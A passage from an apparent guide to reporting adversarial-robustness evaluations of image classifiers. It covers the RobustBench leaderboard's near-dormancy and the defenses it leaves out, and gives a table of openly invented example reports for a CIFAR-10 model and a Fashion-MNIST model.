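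It is less clear whether anyone still maintains the leaderboard. At the end of August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last change to the leaderboard's code as March 31, 2025. The maintainers had not archived the project to mark it as closed. But the newest model on the leaderboard still dated from 2024 when Bunzel examined it, and Wu and colleagues' 2025 transformer was missing in April 2026. The leaderboard therefore seems available but nearly dormant, and ranking first on it no longer shows that a model is the best one known.

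Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In 2021, the maintainers paid $2 a month to store the models and ran the evaluations on their research groups' own machines. The work of checking submissions is harder to fund. Evaluators don't have to wait for an update, because they can use the published code to run the same test on any suitable model. The result is comparable if they keep the settings unchanged.

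RobustBench leaves out Fashion-MNIST and most randomized defenses, including diffusion purifiers that add fresh noise and four of the nine defenses in Mahmood and colleagues' study. Feature Distillation probably couldn't appear on it either, because it rounds values during compression, which destroys the gradient. RobustBench also has no column for rejected images, which a detector such as Buffer Zones would need. For these defenses, and for everything on Fashion-MNIST, evaluators have to publish enough detail for readers to repeat the test.

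### Two example reports

The table shows an example of such a report, with invented models and figures. The first model is an ordinary adversarially trained network that passes every check. The evaluator had to retrain the second model. It failed one check, so its report includes a figure lower than its accuracy under the suite.

| | Invented CIFAR-10 model | Invented Fashion-MNIST model |
|---|---|---|
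| Architecture | WideResNet-28-10 | Small network with two convolutional layers |
| Training | Adversarial, at 8/255 | Adversarial, at 0.1 |
| Extra or generated data | None | None |
| Source of weights | Developers | Retrained with the developers' code |
| Departures from the original | None | 60 passes through the data instead of 100 |
| Threat model | White-box, untargeted, L-infinity | White-box, untargeted, L-infinity |
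| Limit, on pixels from 0 to 1 | 8/255 | 0.1 |
| Largest change in the attacked images | 8/255 | 0.1 |
| Test images | All 10,000 | All 10,000 |
| Clean accuracy, published | 88.10% | 86.50% |
| Clean accuracy, measured | 88.10% | 85.90% |
| Undefended network, clean | 95.60% | 91.80% |
| Undefended network, under the suite | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Attack suite | AutoAttack, standard version | The Fashion-MNIST suite recommended earlier |
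| Accuracy under the suite, with 95% interval | 54.20% ± 0.98 | 70.40% ± 0.89 |
| Accuracy at other limits | 72.60% at 4/255, 36.50% at 12/255, 0.00% at 0.5 | 78.80% at 0.05, 8.90% at 0.2, 0.00% at 0.5 |
| Checks | All passed | Square Attack went 0.90 points below the gradient attacks |
| Further attacks | Longer Square Attack, examples from a surrogate | Adaptive attack with gradients estimated from queries |
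| Lowest known accuracy | 54.17% | 69.10% |
| Training runs under the suite | 53.80%, 54.20%, 54.60% | One run, so no claim about the method |
| Published files | Outcomes per image, attacked images, code, weights, library versions | Outcomes per image, attacked images, code, weights, library versions |
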